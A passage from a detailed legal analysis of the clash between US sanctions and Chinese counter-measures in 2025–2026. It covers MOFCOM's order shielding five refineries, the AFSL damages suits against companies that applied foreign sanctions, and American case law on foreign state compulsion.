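The text of the Rules supports Squire Patton Boggs's reading, at least on penalties, because Article 13 lets MOFCOM fine only "a citizen, legal person or other organization of China". The AFSL gives some support to Debevoise's reading, because the order cites it and its ban is not limited to Chinese nationals. The American executive may therefore be safe from a fine under the Blocking Rules but still exposed under the AFSL. Debevoise notes that, like other international firms in China, it is not admitted to practise Chinese law. MOFCOM could settle the question by issuing brief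 guidance.

Local branches of foreign banks are another difficult case. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese branches of banks such as Citi would risk violating the order if they froze a refinery's account. American law requires the freeze because a branch of an American bank is a US person. The EU statute would not bind a branch of an American bank, but it is less clear whether a branch registered in China counts as an "organization of China".

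The order helps the refineries much less outside China, where foreign companies face no fine under the Rules, although a Chinese company harmed by their compliance with the sanctions may sue them in China. After Hengli was designated, its parent group reportedly cut the refinery's stake in a Singapore trading company from 100 percent to 5 percent, and Chinese local government entities took the rest. This put the trading company outside OFAC's 50 percent rule. According to Geopolitechs, traders still doubted that the change would reassure the company's business partners.

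### Washington's reply

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded at a press conference on 6 May. Squire Patton Boggs reports that he said any entity that complied with the Chinese order, expressly including foreign banks, would risk secondary sanctions and could lose access to the American financial system, and that the Treasury would lead enforcement.

If the law firm's paraphrase is accurate, Rubio described the threat more broadly than the American rules do. Those rules penalise significant transactions with the refineries, and obeying a Chinese ministry is not itself a ground for sanctions. A bank in Dalian with no refinery customers can comply with the order without giving OFAC grounds to sanction it. But a bank that keeps Hengli's account because the order requires it is doing what Washington threatens to penalise, and Rubio's answer suggests that it should not expect leniency for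 having followed Chinese law.

Morrison Foerster cites media reports that, after visiting China later that month, Trump was considering lifting the sanctions on the refineries. If he did, the conflict over the five companies would end without any court ruling on it.

### Subsidy investigations: forbidding people to answer

The Ministry of Justice first used Order 835 on 15 May 2026, a month after the order took effect, in response to an investigation under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation. The regulation lets the European Commission examine whether money from a foreign government has given a company an unfair advantage in the EU. If the Commission finds that it has, it can impose conditions, exclude the company from public contracts or block a takeover.

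The European Commission was investigating Nuctech, a state-linked Chinese maker of security scanners. China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) had already declared in January 2025 that such investigations created trade and investment barriers. The Commission then reportedly required Chinese banks to disclose extensive information held in China. China's Justice Ministry found the demand to be improper extraterritorial jurisdiction and prohibited anyone from helping to carry it out. Morrison Foerster knew of no final EU decision penalising Nuctech, so Beijing had intervened while the Commission was still gathering evidence.

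The second case was about JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer that wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in late May because it suspected that cheap finance, tax breaks and grants from the Chinese state had let JD.com offer better terms. On 19 August the Justice Ministry issued another finding, even shorter than the May order against the American sanctions. The ministry called the EU's cross-border investigative practices towards Chinese entities improper and forbade any organisation or individual to implement them or help to do so, according to the text reproduced in Yangtse Evening Post's *司法部发布公告 认定欧盟相关做法构成不当域外管辖* (2026). The next day a MOFCOM spokesperson complained that the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it unrelated to the investigation, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition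 to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026).

ABC Color's *China acusa a la UE de extralimitarse en su investigación a JD.com* (2026) reports that the EU defends its new trade tools as protection for its internal market. The EU has a strong territorial claim to review the purchase of a German retailer. China's objection is stronger where the Commission wants records held in China, from banks that are not buying anything in Germany. The Commission would answer that it cannot tell whether a loan was subsidised without seeing its terms. A narrower request probably would not have satisfied Beijing, because Chinese officials quoted by Debevoise attacked the subsidy investigations in general as discriminatory and protectionist.

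These findings extend the conflict from trade, where companies have to decide whether to sell or pay, to information, much as Ontario's law on business records did in 1947. A Shanghai bank in the JD.com case may have no interest in the takeover but still has to decide whether to answer a letter asking for loan records. It breaks Chinese law if it sends them, and the Commission may treat it as uncooperative if it does not. A compliance department that only checks customers against sanctions lists would miss this risk.

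It is unclear whom the findings bind outside China. The August text contains no territorial limit. Debevoise thinks Order 835 arguably applies abroad, but doubts that a request to a company inside the EU would count as improper, because the EU has an obvious connection with the company. On that view, a bank's Frankfurt office could hand over records already kept in Frankfurt, but its head office in Shanghai could not send records there for that purpose.

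The Chinese finding may leave JD.com itself worse off. The law firm CMS observes in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) that the Commission will decide, under EU law, whether the finding ultimately obstructs the takeover. If the bank records would have shown that JD.com borrowed at market rates, the finding has kept evidence from the Commission that could have helped the company. JD.com could ask Beijing for an exemption, but doing so would tell the government that its protection is unwelcome.

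### The Responsible Business Alliance: forbidding people to be audited

On 5 August 2026 MOFCOM used the AFSL against organisations that inspect supply chains. It put six American organisations on its countermeasures list and forbade organisations and individuals in China to do business or cooperate with them. The best known is the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), whose standards and audits many multinationals use to check how their Chinese suppliers treat workers, handle waste and prevent bribery. The others are Applied DNA Sciences, Stratum Reservoir, Altana Technologies, Verite Group and Human Rights in China. MOFCOM did not freeze their assets or bar their staff from entering China.

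The order accuses the six of having "assisted and supported" American sanctions related to Xinjiang. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, American customs officers presume that goods from Xinjiang, or from companies on the act's list, involve forced labour. The United States had added 43 companies to the list on 31 July. Importers use audits, DNA tags and chemical tests to prove where their cotton or minerals came from.

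Morrison Foerster wrote that MOFCOM had stated no connection between the two events. The order does not mention the American list, but Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers* points out that the ministry's spokesperson connected them in remarks on the same day. *中国商务部宣布对美多项反制措施，要求美方立即撤销错误做法* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, supports this, reporting that the spokesperson complained about the July additions while explaining the Chinese measures, which he called restrained overall.

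Suppose an American retailer buys shirts from a factory in Jiangsu and wants an RBA audit of the factory to get the shirts through customs. The factory is no longer allowed to admit the auditors or send them its employment records. Both companies can obey the law, because the retailer can buy its shirts in Vietnam and the factory can look for other customers. But they lose their trade with each other, even if none of the factory's cotton came from Xinjiang.

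Chinese commentators cited by Morrison Foerster argue that the RBA had turned an American sanction into a condition of doing business, since its code required suppliers to show that they used nothing from Xinjiang. They also say its audits supplied data for American enforcement and treated Chinese factories more harshly than Western ones. The Chinese authorities have not adopted these explanations. The complaint about the code has some basis, because a private audit can spread an American rule to factories whose goods never reach the United States. But the ban also ends RBA audits for bribery and pollution, which have nothing to do with Xinjiang. Because the order does not name a particular audit or report, other auditors cannot tell what they would have to avoid.

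Morrison Foerster thinks even using an RBA questionnaire without the RBA's involvement may be risky, because a company would still be relying on the system that China has penalised. The firm reads "organizations and individuals within China" as covering foreign nationals there. An American manager in Suzhou may be able to ignore the May prohibition order but probably cannot arrange an RBA audit. Order 834 creates a further risk for anyone who collects the same supply-chain information by other means.

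### The autumn of 2026

On 6 November China's legislature extended the limits on information to bribery investigations through the Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law, which took effect the same day. Article 25, quoted in AnJie Broad's *当“长臂”遇上“反制* (2026), bars foreign bodies from conducting anti-corruption investigations in China without official consent. It also bars organisations and individuals in China from giving them evidence, data or other help.

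Earlier Chinese laws already restricted much of this. In *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives*, Casares-Lauritsen lists provisions on data security, personal information, securities and criminal investigations. The new law applies such a restriction specifically to corruption cases, in which American prosecutors reward companies for cooperating fully. A multinational that discovers its Chinese subsidiary has paid bribes may therefore need the Chinese government's consent before it can earn leniency from American prosecutors.

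On 5 November the US State Department sanctioned two Chinese companies over dealings connected with Cuba, reportedly the first such sanctions on Chinese firms. The Blocking Rules appear to have been written for this kind of case, in which the US punishes Chinese companies over a third country. On 7 November MOFCOM condemned the sanctions and reserved the right to take "necessary measures" (谢, 2026, *商务部：坚决反对美方以涉及第三方为由制裁中国企业*), but it announced no new order under the Rules.

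MOFCOM does not appear to have issued a second prohibition order by late November. A bank in China that closes either company's accounts therefore seems to violate no order, though it may already be breaching the AFSL. It is harder to tell whether MOFCOM has exempted anyone from the May order or fined anyone for violating it, because the Rules do not require it to publish either decision.

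## Damages suits in Chinese courts against those who apply foreign sanctions

A company that refuses Chinese business because of foreign sanctions can face a damages suit in China even if no ministry fines it. Article 12 of the AFSL bans implementing discriminatory foreign measures and lets Chinese companies sue over breaches, but none seems to have done so for more than three years after the law took effect. Nanjing Maritime Court's *Trial Report on Foreign and Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan-related Cases* (2025) calls a suit it handled in 2024 the first in the country. That suit was settled. A contract case in Shanghai has since produced a judgment, and Chinese courts accepted at least three more suits in the first half of 2026.

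### Who can sue whom

The claimant must be a Chinese citizen or organisation. It must show that the defendant infringed its lawful rights by implementing, or helping to implement, a foreign measure of this kind. It can then ask the court to order the defendant to stop and to pay for the loss. Article 12 does not cap the damages or require the claimant to be on a sanctions list. If a bank freezes a payment because the recipient is sanctioned, the unlisted company that sent the money can also try to sue.

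Anyone can be sued, including a foreign company that MOFCOM could not fine under the Blocking Rules, such as a Swiss manufacturer with no Chinese subsidiary. A Chinese court can hear a tort claim (a claim for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract) if the wrong occurred in its district, according to Zhong Lun's *A Preliminary Study of Dispute Resolution Practice under China’s Anti-Sanctions Legal Framework*. A Chinese supplier whose payment never arrives can argue that it suffered the wrong where it is based.

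Calling the claim a tort may also spare a Chinese supplier from having to sue abroad. Most international contracts send disputes to foreign arbitrators or judges, and a claim for breach of contract would normally have to go there. Clyde & Co's *Operationalizing the People Republic of China (“PRC”)’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Regime* (2026) points out that a claimant may avoid this by suing over the defendant's compliance with foreign sanctions instead of over the unpaid bill.

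The Chinese government wants people to bring these suits. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for research on trade controls, notes that the implementing provisions of March 2025 encourage law firms to represent Chinese companies in them.

### A ship in a Chinese yard

In 2023 a Swiss marine-equipment company hired a Chinese engineering company to build equipment modules for one of its ships, for about $19.45 million. The Chinese company finished the work on 7 June 2024. Five days later OFAC put it on the SDN list, alleging that it had supplied services to Russia's defence industry. The Swiss company stopped the last payment of $11.86 million. It said that settling in dollars could draw an American bank into a violation, and told the Chinese company to get off the list first.

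The ship was still in China, and in September the Nanjing Maritime Court arrested it at the Chinese company's request. Chinese maritime law allows such an arrest regardless of any arbitration clause in the contract. The owner could continue refitting the ship in the yard but could not sail it away. On 11 October the Chinese company sued under Article 12 for more than 86 million yuan.

According to the official summary in the case database of China's Supreme People's Court (人民法院案例库, *某海洋工程公司与S设备公司侵权责任纠纷案*, 2025), the judges explained to the Swiss company the consequences under Chinese law of helping to enforce foreign sanctions, and both sides then asked for mediation. The Swiss company obtained permission from the sanctioning state to pay, deposited 99.7 million yuan with the court and got its ship back. The parties settled on 19 November, 39 days after the suit began, and the court paid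 the Chinese company out of the deposit.

According to Morrison Foerster (2025), OFAC's licence allowed the Swiss company to pay the court rather than the listed company. Nobody has published how the Swiss company obtained the licence or how long that took. The arrangement let it satisfy both governments, but depended on OFAC's consent, which a Chinese judge cannot order.

The contract referred disputes to the London Court of International Arbitration, but the Swiss company never asked the Nanjing court to enforce that clause. It may have had little reason to, since a long argument about jurisdiction would have kept its ship in the yard. Zhong Lun suggests that the company may not have objected to paying, provided it could do so without breaching sanctions, in which case the suit did not have to overcome strong resistance.

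Wolters Kluwer's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* discusses an article, reportedly by a judge named Tan Xiaoqing, that defends the court's jurisdiction. Tan reasoned that the refusal to pay had left the Chinese company unable to pay its subcontractors and repay its bank loans, which was the kind of loss tort law requires. He also treated the right to sue under Article 12 as mandatory, so that an arbitration clause could not remove it. That goes further than ordinary Chinese practice. The Supreme People's Court has held that an arbitration clause still binds the parties when the same conduct is both a tort and a breach of contract, and withholding the price of finished work is a clear example of such conduct. The settlement left this conflict unresolved.

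### Hikvision's cargo

The Shanghai Maritime Court issued the first judgment, which the Supreme People's Court published as a model case on 24 June 2026. The published version does not name the parties, but Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) identifies the claimant as the Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a large surveillance camera maker based in Hangzhou, and the main defendant as the Singapore container line Ocean Network Express.

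In October 2022 the carrier agreed to carry Hikvision equipment from Shanghai to Panama. The terms on its bill of lading, the document a buyer needs to claim the goods, provided for Singapore law and the Singapore High Court. They also let the carrier return cargo if the shipment involved "risks or adverse consequences". The carrier loaded the goods but refused to issue the bill of lading until the Shanghai court ordered it to.

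When the cargo reached Panama in November, the carrier asked who the end users were. Hikvision's subsidiary disclosed that some of the goods were going to Venezuela and Nicaragua and refused to say more. In June 2023 the carrier shipped everything back to Shanghai. The carrier said that the parent company in Hangzhou was on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, and that without knowing the end users it could not rule out a breach of US sanctions in two high-risk countries. The subsidiary refused to take the goods back and sued for their full value.

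The claim was for breach of contract, unlike the one in Nanjing. Article 12 came in as an answer to the carrier's defence, and the court reasoned as follows:

1. The clauses choosing Singapore law and Singapore courts were standard terms that the parties had never negotiated, so they were invalid. Chinese law applied because it had the closest connection with the dispute.
2. Even a valid choice of Singapore law would not have helped the carrier. A Chinese statute on cross-border disputes gives mandatory Chinese rules priority over whatever law the parties choose, and Article 12 is such a rule.
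3. A carrier that refuses to perform because it fears US sanctions is helping to implement them against a Chinese organisation.
4. That fear can therefore neither excuse the breach nor reduce the damages.

The court awarded the full value of the cargo, 4.99 million yuan (about $700,000), plus interest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the court dismissed the carrier's counterclaim for container charges and that neither side appealed.

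US law may never have required the refusal. The Entity List limits what Hikvision can receive, but it does not forbid a Singapore company to carry Hikvision's products to Panama. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first court decision rejecting compliance with foreign sanctions as a defence* therefore treats the case as overcompliance. The carrier's argument from the Entity List was weak. Its second reason was stronger, because a careful carrier might question any shipper, Chinese or not, about cargo bound for Venezuela. The court still attributed the refusal to the measures against Hikvision. If later courts follow it, a company with an ordinary reason for caution could lose that defence by also citing a Chinese company's place on a US list.

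The court's published summary describes the shipper as sanctioned, whereas Morrison Foerster found that only its parent company was. If the law firm is right, a company that has never been listed can invoke Article 12 because of measures against an affiliate. Businesses that check only their direct customers for exposure to the AFSL would then overlook many possible claimants.

Chinese courts had often rejected sanctions as an excuse before the AFSL existed, so the judgment also changed less than the headlines suggested. Zhong Lun describes a case filed in Shanghai in 2018 in which the defendant claimed that sanctions made payment impossible. The judges replied that the defendant could have exchanged renminbi for dollars in China. In another case from that year, a court in Yunnan held that a foreign-trade company should have foreseen an American freeze on payments. Article 12 adds a ground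 that does not depend on how difficult or foreseeable the obstacle was.

### Haiyue's 40 million dollars

The defendants in the next two suits belong to American banking groups, which US law binds directly. In July 2023 Haiyue Energy, a state-controlled Chinese company, sent about $40 million to China Oil and Petroleum Company in Hong Kong to buy oil. The money went through two correspondent banks in the United States and never arrived. In February 2024 OFAC designated the Hong Kong company as an alleged front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In May 2024 one bank told Haiyue that it had released the funds to OFAC, and the other said that it had frozen them on OFAC's instructions.

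Haiyue, a Hong Kong company, sued Citibank in Shanghai in February 2026 for $27 million and JPMorgan in Beijing in March for $13.5 million, according to Placera's *JPMorgan, Citigroup Sued by HY Energy Over Alleged Failure of Funds Transfer*. Morrison Foerster identifies the defendants as the banks' Chinese subsidiaries. The US government had required the banks to withhold the money from Haiyue. Haiyue is also seeking interest, and argues that the banks helped carry out discriminatory measures against a Chinese enterprise.

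The dates weaken the banks' defence. A freeze in 2024 explains why the money could not move afterwards, but not why a transfer sent seven months earlier failed to arrive. The banks might answer that they already suspected a link with the Revolutionary Guards, whose property was frozen long before. OFAC has not sanctioned Haiyue, so the company must persuade the court that a measure against its supplier infringed its own rights. The Chinese subsidiaries may also reply that other companies in the group handled the transfers.

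### Wingtech and Nexperia

Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia in 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law to give himself power to block company decisions that could damage Nexperia's production capacity in Europe. He alleged that Nexperia's chief executive was moving capacity to a foreign company of his own. A week later the Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam appeal court, suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's votes under an independent administrator. The minister suspended his order in November, but the court's measures remained in force, and in February 2026 the Chamber ordered an investigation of the company.

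The result resembles *Fruehauf*, in which a Paris court took control of a French company away from its American majority owner. Fruehauf's American directors appealed in France, whereas Wingtech sued Nexperia and its senior managers in China, where the Intermediate People's Court in Dongguan accepted the case on 22 May 2026.

The Dutch authorities require Nexperia's managers to run the company without Wingtech's control. Wingtech wants that control back and is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in damages. It asks the Dongguan court to declare that the defendants implemented discriminatory Dutch measures, and to order them either to help end the Dutch proceedings or to transfer all of Nexperia's shares back to it. The managers may be unable to obey such an order, because they can ask the Enterprise Chamber to end the proceedings, but only the Chamber can restore the votes it took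 from Wingtech.

The court will also have to decide whether the Dutch measures discriminated against a Chinese company. Nexperia can point out that the minister acted under a general law and in response to allegations about one executive. Wingtech can reply that the Dutch investigation partly concerned Wingtech's place on the US Entity List.

Haiyue's cases were pending in mid-July 2026, and Stephenson Harwood's *Sanctions, export controls and other trade restrictions* (2026) described Wingtech's as pending on 7 August. Both claimants are listed companies, so any ruling should appear in their investor announcements.

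### Whether a contract can avoid the conflict

A clause choosing foreign law offers little protection in a Chinese court after the Hikvision judgment. The judges had already struck out the Singapore clauses on another ground, so they did not need to decide whether the AFSL overrides a valid clause. But the Supreme People's Court publicised that point, and lower courts usually follow a model case even though it does not bind them.

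The effect of arbitration clauses is less certain. A Chinese court has accepted a case despite an arbitration clause, but no published ruling has overridden such a clause over a defendant's objection.

Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese courts tend to respect clauses that excuse a party from performing if sanctions interfere, as long as the AFSL and the Blocking Rules do not apply. A Chinese exporter and a Greek shipowner could presumably agree that the ship need not call at a sanctioned Russian port, because that sanction does not target a Chinese company. If the exporter is the target, the clause may serve only as evidence of the motive that Article 12 forbids. Pinsent Masons' *When sanctions collide* warns banks about loan terms that let them stop lending or demand early repayment once a borrower is sanctioned.

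### When home law requires the refusal

The Swiss company and the Singapore carrier were both acting on a third country's measures rather than obeying their own governments, and the carrier may have done more than those measures required. The two cases therefore leave open whether a defendant can rely on a legal duty in its home country, which is the question in Haiyue's and Wingtech's suits.

Article 12 contains no exception for defendants who have a legal duty to apply foreign sanctions. A court might hesitate to add one, because most American sanctions are carried out by US persons who are legally required to do so. An exception would exempt them and leave mainly non-US persons who overcomply open to suit. In a case filed in Liaoning in 2019, before the AFSL, a customer on a sanctions list sued a bank over its frozen account, and a Chinese court accepted the bank's sanctions defence. Under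 the guidance attached to the Nanjing case, judges should favour mediation for defendants who acted without malice and agree to stop applying the foreign measure, but an American bank cannot lawfully agree to that without a licence.

Whether a defendant can obey both states can depend on the remedy. Haiyue is not on a US list, so the banks could probably pay it damages from their own funds without breaking American law, while the original $40 million stayed frozen. They would in effect lose the money twice. Nexperia's managers could not obey both courts if the Dongguan court ordered them to undo what the Dutch court had imposed.

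### Collecting the money outside China

A claimant does not need a foreign court to enforce a judgment if the defendant has enough property in China. The Nanjing claimant had a ship, and Haiyue has sued banks with Chinese operations. Ocean Network Express's Shanghai affiliate was a co-defendant. Wingtech could try to seize Nexperia's interests in its Chinese business, though these may not cover 8 billion yuan.

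Without such property, a judgment may be worth little. Zhong Lun notes that China and Switzerland have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, and knows of no Swiss court that has enforced a Chinese one. The firm thinks such a claimant would do better to start the London arbitration, because most countries have agreed to enforce arbitral awards. The claimant would then give up the main advantage of Article 12 and have to argue the sanctions question before arbitrators who may apply English law.

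Courts in England, Australia and the United States have enforced ordinary Chinese money judgments. A judgment that penalises someone for obeying American sanctions would be much harder to enforce in the United States, and a Dutch court would be very unlikely to enforce an order to reverse its own decision. RPC's *Financial Sanctions* (2026) describes applications in England to stop, on public policy grounds, the enforcement of judgments and awards against debtors who had defaulted for fear of breaching sanctions.

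Foreign defendants may also try to stop a Chinese suit before judgment. In May 2026 a London appeal court upheld an injunction that prevents the Russian bank VTB from suing JPMorgan in Russia for $156 million in frozen funds (Janes, 2026, *VTB Can't Lift Block On $156M JPMorgan Russian Funds Case*). A company with an English arbitration clause might seek the same protection against a suit in Nanjing. The injunction would worry a claimant with business in England, but a shipyard with none could ignore it. Seeking one might also be risky for a company with assets in China. The 2025 implementing provisions let Beijing impose countermeasures on foreigners who use litigation abroad to harm China's interests, and officials might apply them to the company's request.

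## Whether a foreign legal command excuses a breach

American courts sometimes accept a defence of foreign state compulsion, which excuses a defendant who broke American law because another state's law left them no choice. *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion* explains that international law does not generally require one state to excuse a breach because of a conflict with another state's law, so the defence exists only as far as American law allows it. It seldom helps a company caught between American sanctions and a blocking statute, mainly because blocking statutes rarely order anyone to trade. English judges face a related problem in contract disputes when a debtor argues that American sanctions prevented payment.

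### The Swiss bank records

Société Internationale, a Swiss holding company, sued to recover property that the United States had seized under its Trading with the Enemy Act. The American judge ordered it to produce the records of its Swiss bank. Two weeks before the deadline, the Swiss Federal Attorney confiscated them, because disclosure would have violated Swiss laws on bank secrecy and economic espionage. When the company could not produce the records, the judge dismissed its suit.

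In *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that dismissing a Swiss company's lawsuit was too harsh a penalty for failing to produce records. The company risked criminal prosecution in Switzerland if it complied, had not colluded with the Swiss authorities, and had tried diligently to obey the order. But the justices did not release it from the order. They thought a Swiss company was well placed to ask its own government to relax the law, and the trial judge could still assume that the missing records would have hurt its case.

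Later courts have considered both a party's risk of punishment abroad and its efforts to avoid that risk. In 2013 a federal appeals court in New York rejected Arab Bank's argument that secrecy laws prevented it from handing over records, because the bank had disclosed records in other cases without being prosecuted. In 1992 another appeals court ruled against a Chinese company that had resisted disclosure for months before mentioning Chinese law and then never asked Beijing for permission.

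Asking a foreign government for permission to comply does not guarantee an excuse. According to the American Law Institute's notice *dc circuit court cites foreign relations 4th*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld sanctions on defendants who had tried in good faith to get China's consent to produce records. The order was clear, and the defendants' failure to comply had seriously harmed a national security investigation.

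### An order from Caracas

*Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.*, decided by the federal district court in Delaware in 1970, is the standard example of a successful compulsion defence. Interamerican planned to refine cheap Venezuelan crude in New Jersey and sell the products abroad or to ships in New York harbour, which would exempt it from American tariffs and import quotas. It received its first cargo in January 1960. Two months later its supplier said it would deliver no more, because the Venezuelan government had forbidden any sale of oil that might reach Interamerican.

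Venezuelan officials disliked Interamerican's low prices and one of its owners, Miguel Moreno, whom the press linked to the 1948 coup. In early March they summoned two oil producers and told them to keep Venezuelan oil away from the refinery. A producer that broke the government's rules could lose the right to export oil. When Interamerican's agent asked the responsible minister whether it would help if Moreno left the company, the minister said it would help a great deal.

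Interamerican sued the producers and the trading company for organising a boycott, and claimed three times its losses. The judge dismissed the claim without a trial. He reasoned that when a state compels a trade practice, companies there have to obey, and their acts become in effect the acts of the state. He refused to consider whether the minister had exceeded his powers under Venezuelan law by giving an unpublished, oral order, because American courts should not review the official acts of foreign governments. The defence would have failed if the producers had procured the order or had acted voluntarily under powers the government had given them.

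The judge was also concerned that, without the defence, an American company that received such an order would have to choose which of the two countries to do business in. He did not believe that Congress had meant antitrust law to go so far. This reasoning is hard to transfer to secondary sanctions, because their purpose is to make foreigners choose between the American market and the sanctioned one.

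### When is a conflict "true"?

Nineteen American states accused insurers, including London reinsurers, of conspiring to drive certain environmental insurance policies off the American market. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they had done. In *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. It found no "true conflict" because the reinsurers did not claim that British law required what American law prohibited, or that they could not obey both.

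A foreign law that merely permits the conduct is therefore not enough. The four dissenting justices would have asked more broadly whether it was reasonable to apply American law, considering where the conduct occurred, the nationality of the companies and the strength of each state's interest. They thought these factors clearly favoured Britain. *Throwback Thursday*, a retrospective by a lawyer who worked on the case as a Supreme Court clerk, objects that the dissent quoted the parts of the relevant factors that favoured Britain and left out those that favoured the United States.

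Chinese makers of vitamin C had a better argument than the London reinsurers. American buyers had sued them for fixing export prices, and the Chinese Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required it. The buyers pointed out that China had told the World Trade Organization it no longer controlled vitamin C exports. A jury found for the buyers, who won a $147 million judgment. An appeals court reversed it in 2016, holding that American judges had to accept a foreign government's reasonable account of its own law.

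In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously held that US courts must give a foreign government's statement about its own law respectful consideration but are not bound by it. A court should also ask how clear and well supported the statement is, who made it and for what purpose, and whether it fits what the government has said elsewhere. A letter from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) would help a Chinese bank that says an order compelled it to keep a customer, but the bank could not rely on the letter alone.

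The appeals court reconsidered the case in 2021 and again ruled for the Chinese companies. Shearman's *Second Circuit Takes A Second Look At Chinese Vitamin C Price-fixing Case* explains that the three judges disagreed about whether Chinese law had compelled anything. The dissenting judge thought the system was not mandatory. The majority conceded that a company could technically leave the committee that set prices, but thought the manufacturers had little real choice. In March 2022 the buyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and it declined.

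The majority did not require the companies to prove foreign state compulsion. It treated the true conflict as a first step, then weighed several other factors before dismissing the case out of respect for China. *Throwback Thursday* argues that this misreads *Hartford*, and that the companies should have had to show that China was likely to punish them severely and that they had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict, neither of which it thinks they showed. Under the majority's approach, an exporter in New York may have an easier defence than one elsewhere in the country, at least in antitrust cases. Sanctions cases are less favourable to such arguments because the government usually brings them.

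### Blocking laws in a Cuba prosecution

In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania directly addressed blocking statutes. Bro-Tech, a Pennsylvania company trading as Purolite, made ion-exchange resins, which are used to purify water. In October 2000 a grand jury charged the company, its owners Stefan and Donald Brodie, and its former Canadian sales manager James Sabzali with conspiring to sell resins to Cuba through intermediaries. The resins allegedly came from Philadelphia and Britain.

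In April 1993 Stefan Brodie allegedly sent the company's sales offices a memorandum telling them to ship nothing to Cuba. Canada, Britain and later the EU forbade companies to obey the American embargo on Cuba. The defendants argued that once the memorandum had gone out, anyone who stopped selling would have been obeying the embargo, so the blocking laws compelled them to continue. The Brodies later said their own lawyer had given them similar advice.

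The judge refused to dismiss the charges, for several reasons:

- No court had ever accepted the defence in a criminal case. By prosecuting, the executive branch had already decided that the alleged conduct mattered more than any offence to other governments.
- The blocking laws did not require anyone to sell to Cuba. They left companies free to refuse for any reason except the American embargo.
- No foreign government had given these defendants an order, as Venezuela had given the oil producers, and there was no realistic prospect of prosecution. Their counsel could not say whether anyone had ever been prosecuted under the laws. It would also be very difficult to prove why a company had not made a sale.
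- The laws hardly applied to them. Canada's order had covered only corporations until 1996, the year Sabzali moved to the United States, and Britain's 1980 Act does not punish foreigners for what they do outside Britain.
- The sales had begun in March 1992, more than a year before the memorandum. The judge would not assume that the company's motive had then changed from profit to fear of Canadian prosecutors.

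In *U.S. v. Brodie* (2002), a jury in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania convicted Stefan Brodie of conspiracy. The judge set the conviction aside for lack of evidence, but an appeals court restored it in 2005.

The second reason is the most damaging to companies that rely on blocking laws, but it is not entirely convincing. Suppose a British subsidiary does profitable business in Cuba, and its parent tells it to stop because of the embargo. British law would let it stop for another reason, but it has none, so stopping would be illegal. The blocking law therefore comes very close to requiring it to continue. This argument did not help the Brodies because they were Americans in Pennsylvania and the prosecutors had not charged the British company.

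### What a company would have to show

Taken together, the American cases suggest five conditions:

1. The American law leaves room for the defence. Congress wrote one into the law on job discrimination abroad, and courts have read one into antitrust law. They are unlikely to do so for a law that Congress passed specifically to counter foreign policies.
2. The foreign law required the act that American law forbids, so nobody could obey both.
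3. That requirement was the main reason for the act, and the defendant did not arrange it.
4. Disobeying the foreign law would probably have brought a severe penalty. A criminal conviction qualifies, and the loss of a business licence may.
5. The defendant made a genuine effort to avoid the conflict, including by asking for permission or an exemption.

A defence based on a blocking statute usually fails the last two tests if the company never used the statute's exemption procedure. Suppose the Ohio manufacturer's German subsidiary sells pumps to an Iranian food factory, and the parent argues to an American judge that EU law forbade the subsidiary to obey the embargo. The judge would ask whether the subsidiary had applied to the European Commission for authorisation. If it had not, its position would resemble that of the Chinese company that never asked Beijing. The parent would also find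 it hard to prove that the subsidiary faced a severe penalty, because German fines are low.

Applying to the Commission for authorisation is only of limited help. If the Commission grants it, the subsidiary can obey American law and no longer needs a defence. If the Commission refuses, the subsidiary has good evidence that it tried, but it must still explain why it could not have stopped the sales for a commercial reason. The defence is therefore most useful to a company whose application has been refused or is still pending.

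The conditions may have become somewhat easier to meet since *Brodie*. The judge assumed that nobody could prove why a company had stopped selling, but European courts can now make the company prove that American law was not the reason. A bank lost on that point in Frankfurt. A European company that has already lost such a suit, or faces a court order to keep serving a customer, can show an American judge a specific command and a real burden. That burden would still have to be severe, and having to keep one telephone customer probably would not be enough.

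China's May order names five refineries and came from a ministry, so it resembles the Venezuelan order more closely than the Canadian and British laws did. But it does not order any particular bank to lend or insurer to insure, so the second reason in *Brodie* applies here too. A judge would also ask whether the company had sought an exemption from MOFCOM.

The defence is also of limited use against secondary sanctions. A foreign bank that OFAC designates for handling a refinery's payments has often committed no breach for the defence to excuse. If the bank challenges the designation, an American court mainly asks whether OFAC stayed within its powers and had a reasonable basis for its decision. A Chinese order to keep the refinery's account open would do little to disprove that the bank handled the payments.

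### How OFAC treats blocking laws

From 1975, OFAC's Cuban regulations provided for licences that let American-owned companies in other countries trade with Cuba where "local law requires, or policy in the third country favors" the trade. A Canadian subsidiary could satisfy both governments by applying for one. Congress ended these licences in the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992, and Canada and Britain issued their orders against compliance with the embargo the same year.

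The current ban on Iranian business by American-owned subsidiaries has no exception for foreign blocking laws. The omission looks deliberate, because other American rules take foreign law into account. The rules against joining foreign boycotts, for example, have a limited exception for companies that have to comply with local law.

A company can still mention a blocking law when it applies for a licence or when OFAC is deciding on a penalty. Under the enforcement guidelines, officials consider factors such as wilfulness, management's knowledge, harm to the sanctions programme and cooperation with the investigation. The guidelines do not list conflicting foreign law, but officials can consider it under a final category of "other relevant factors".

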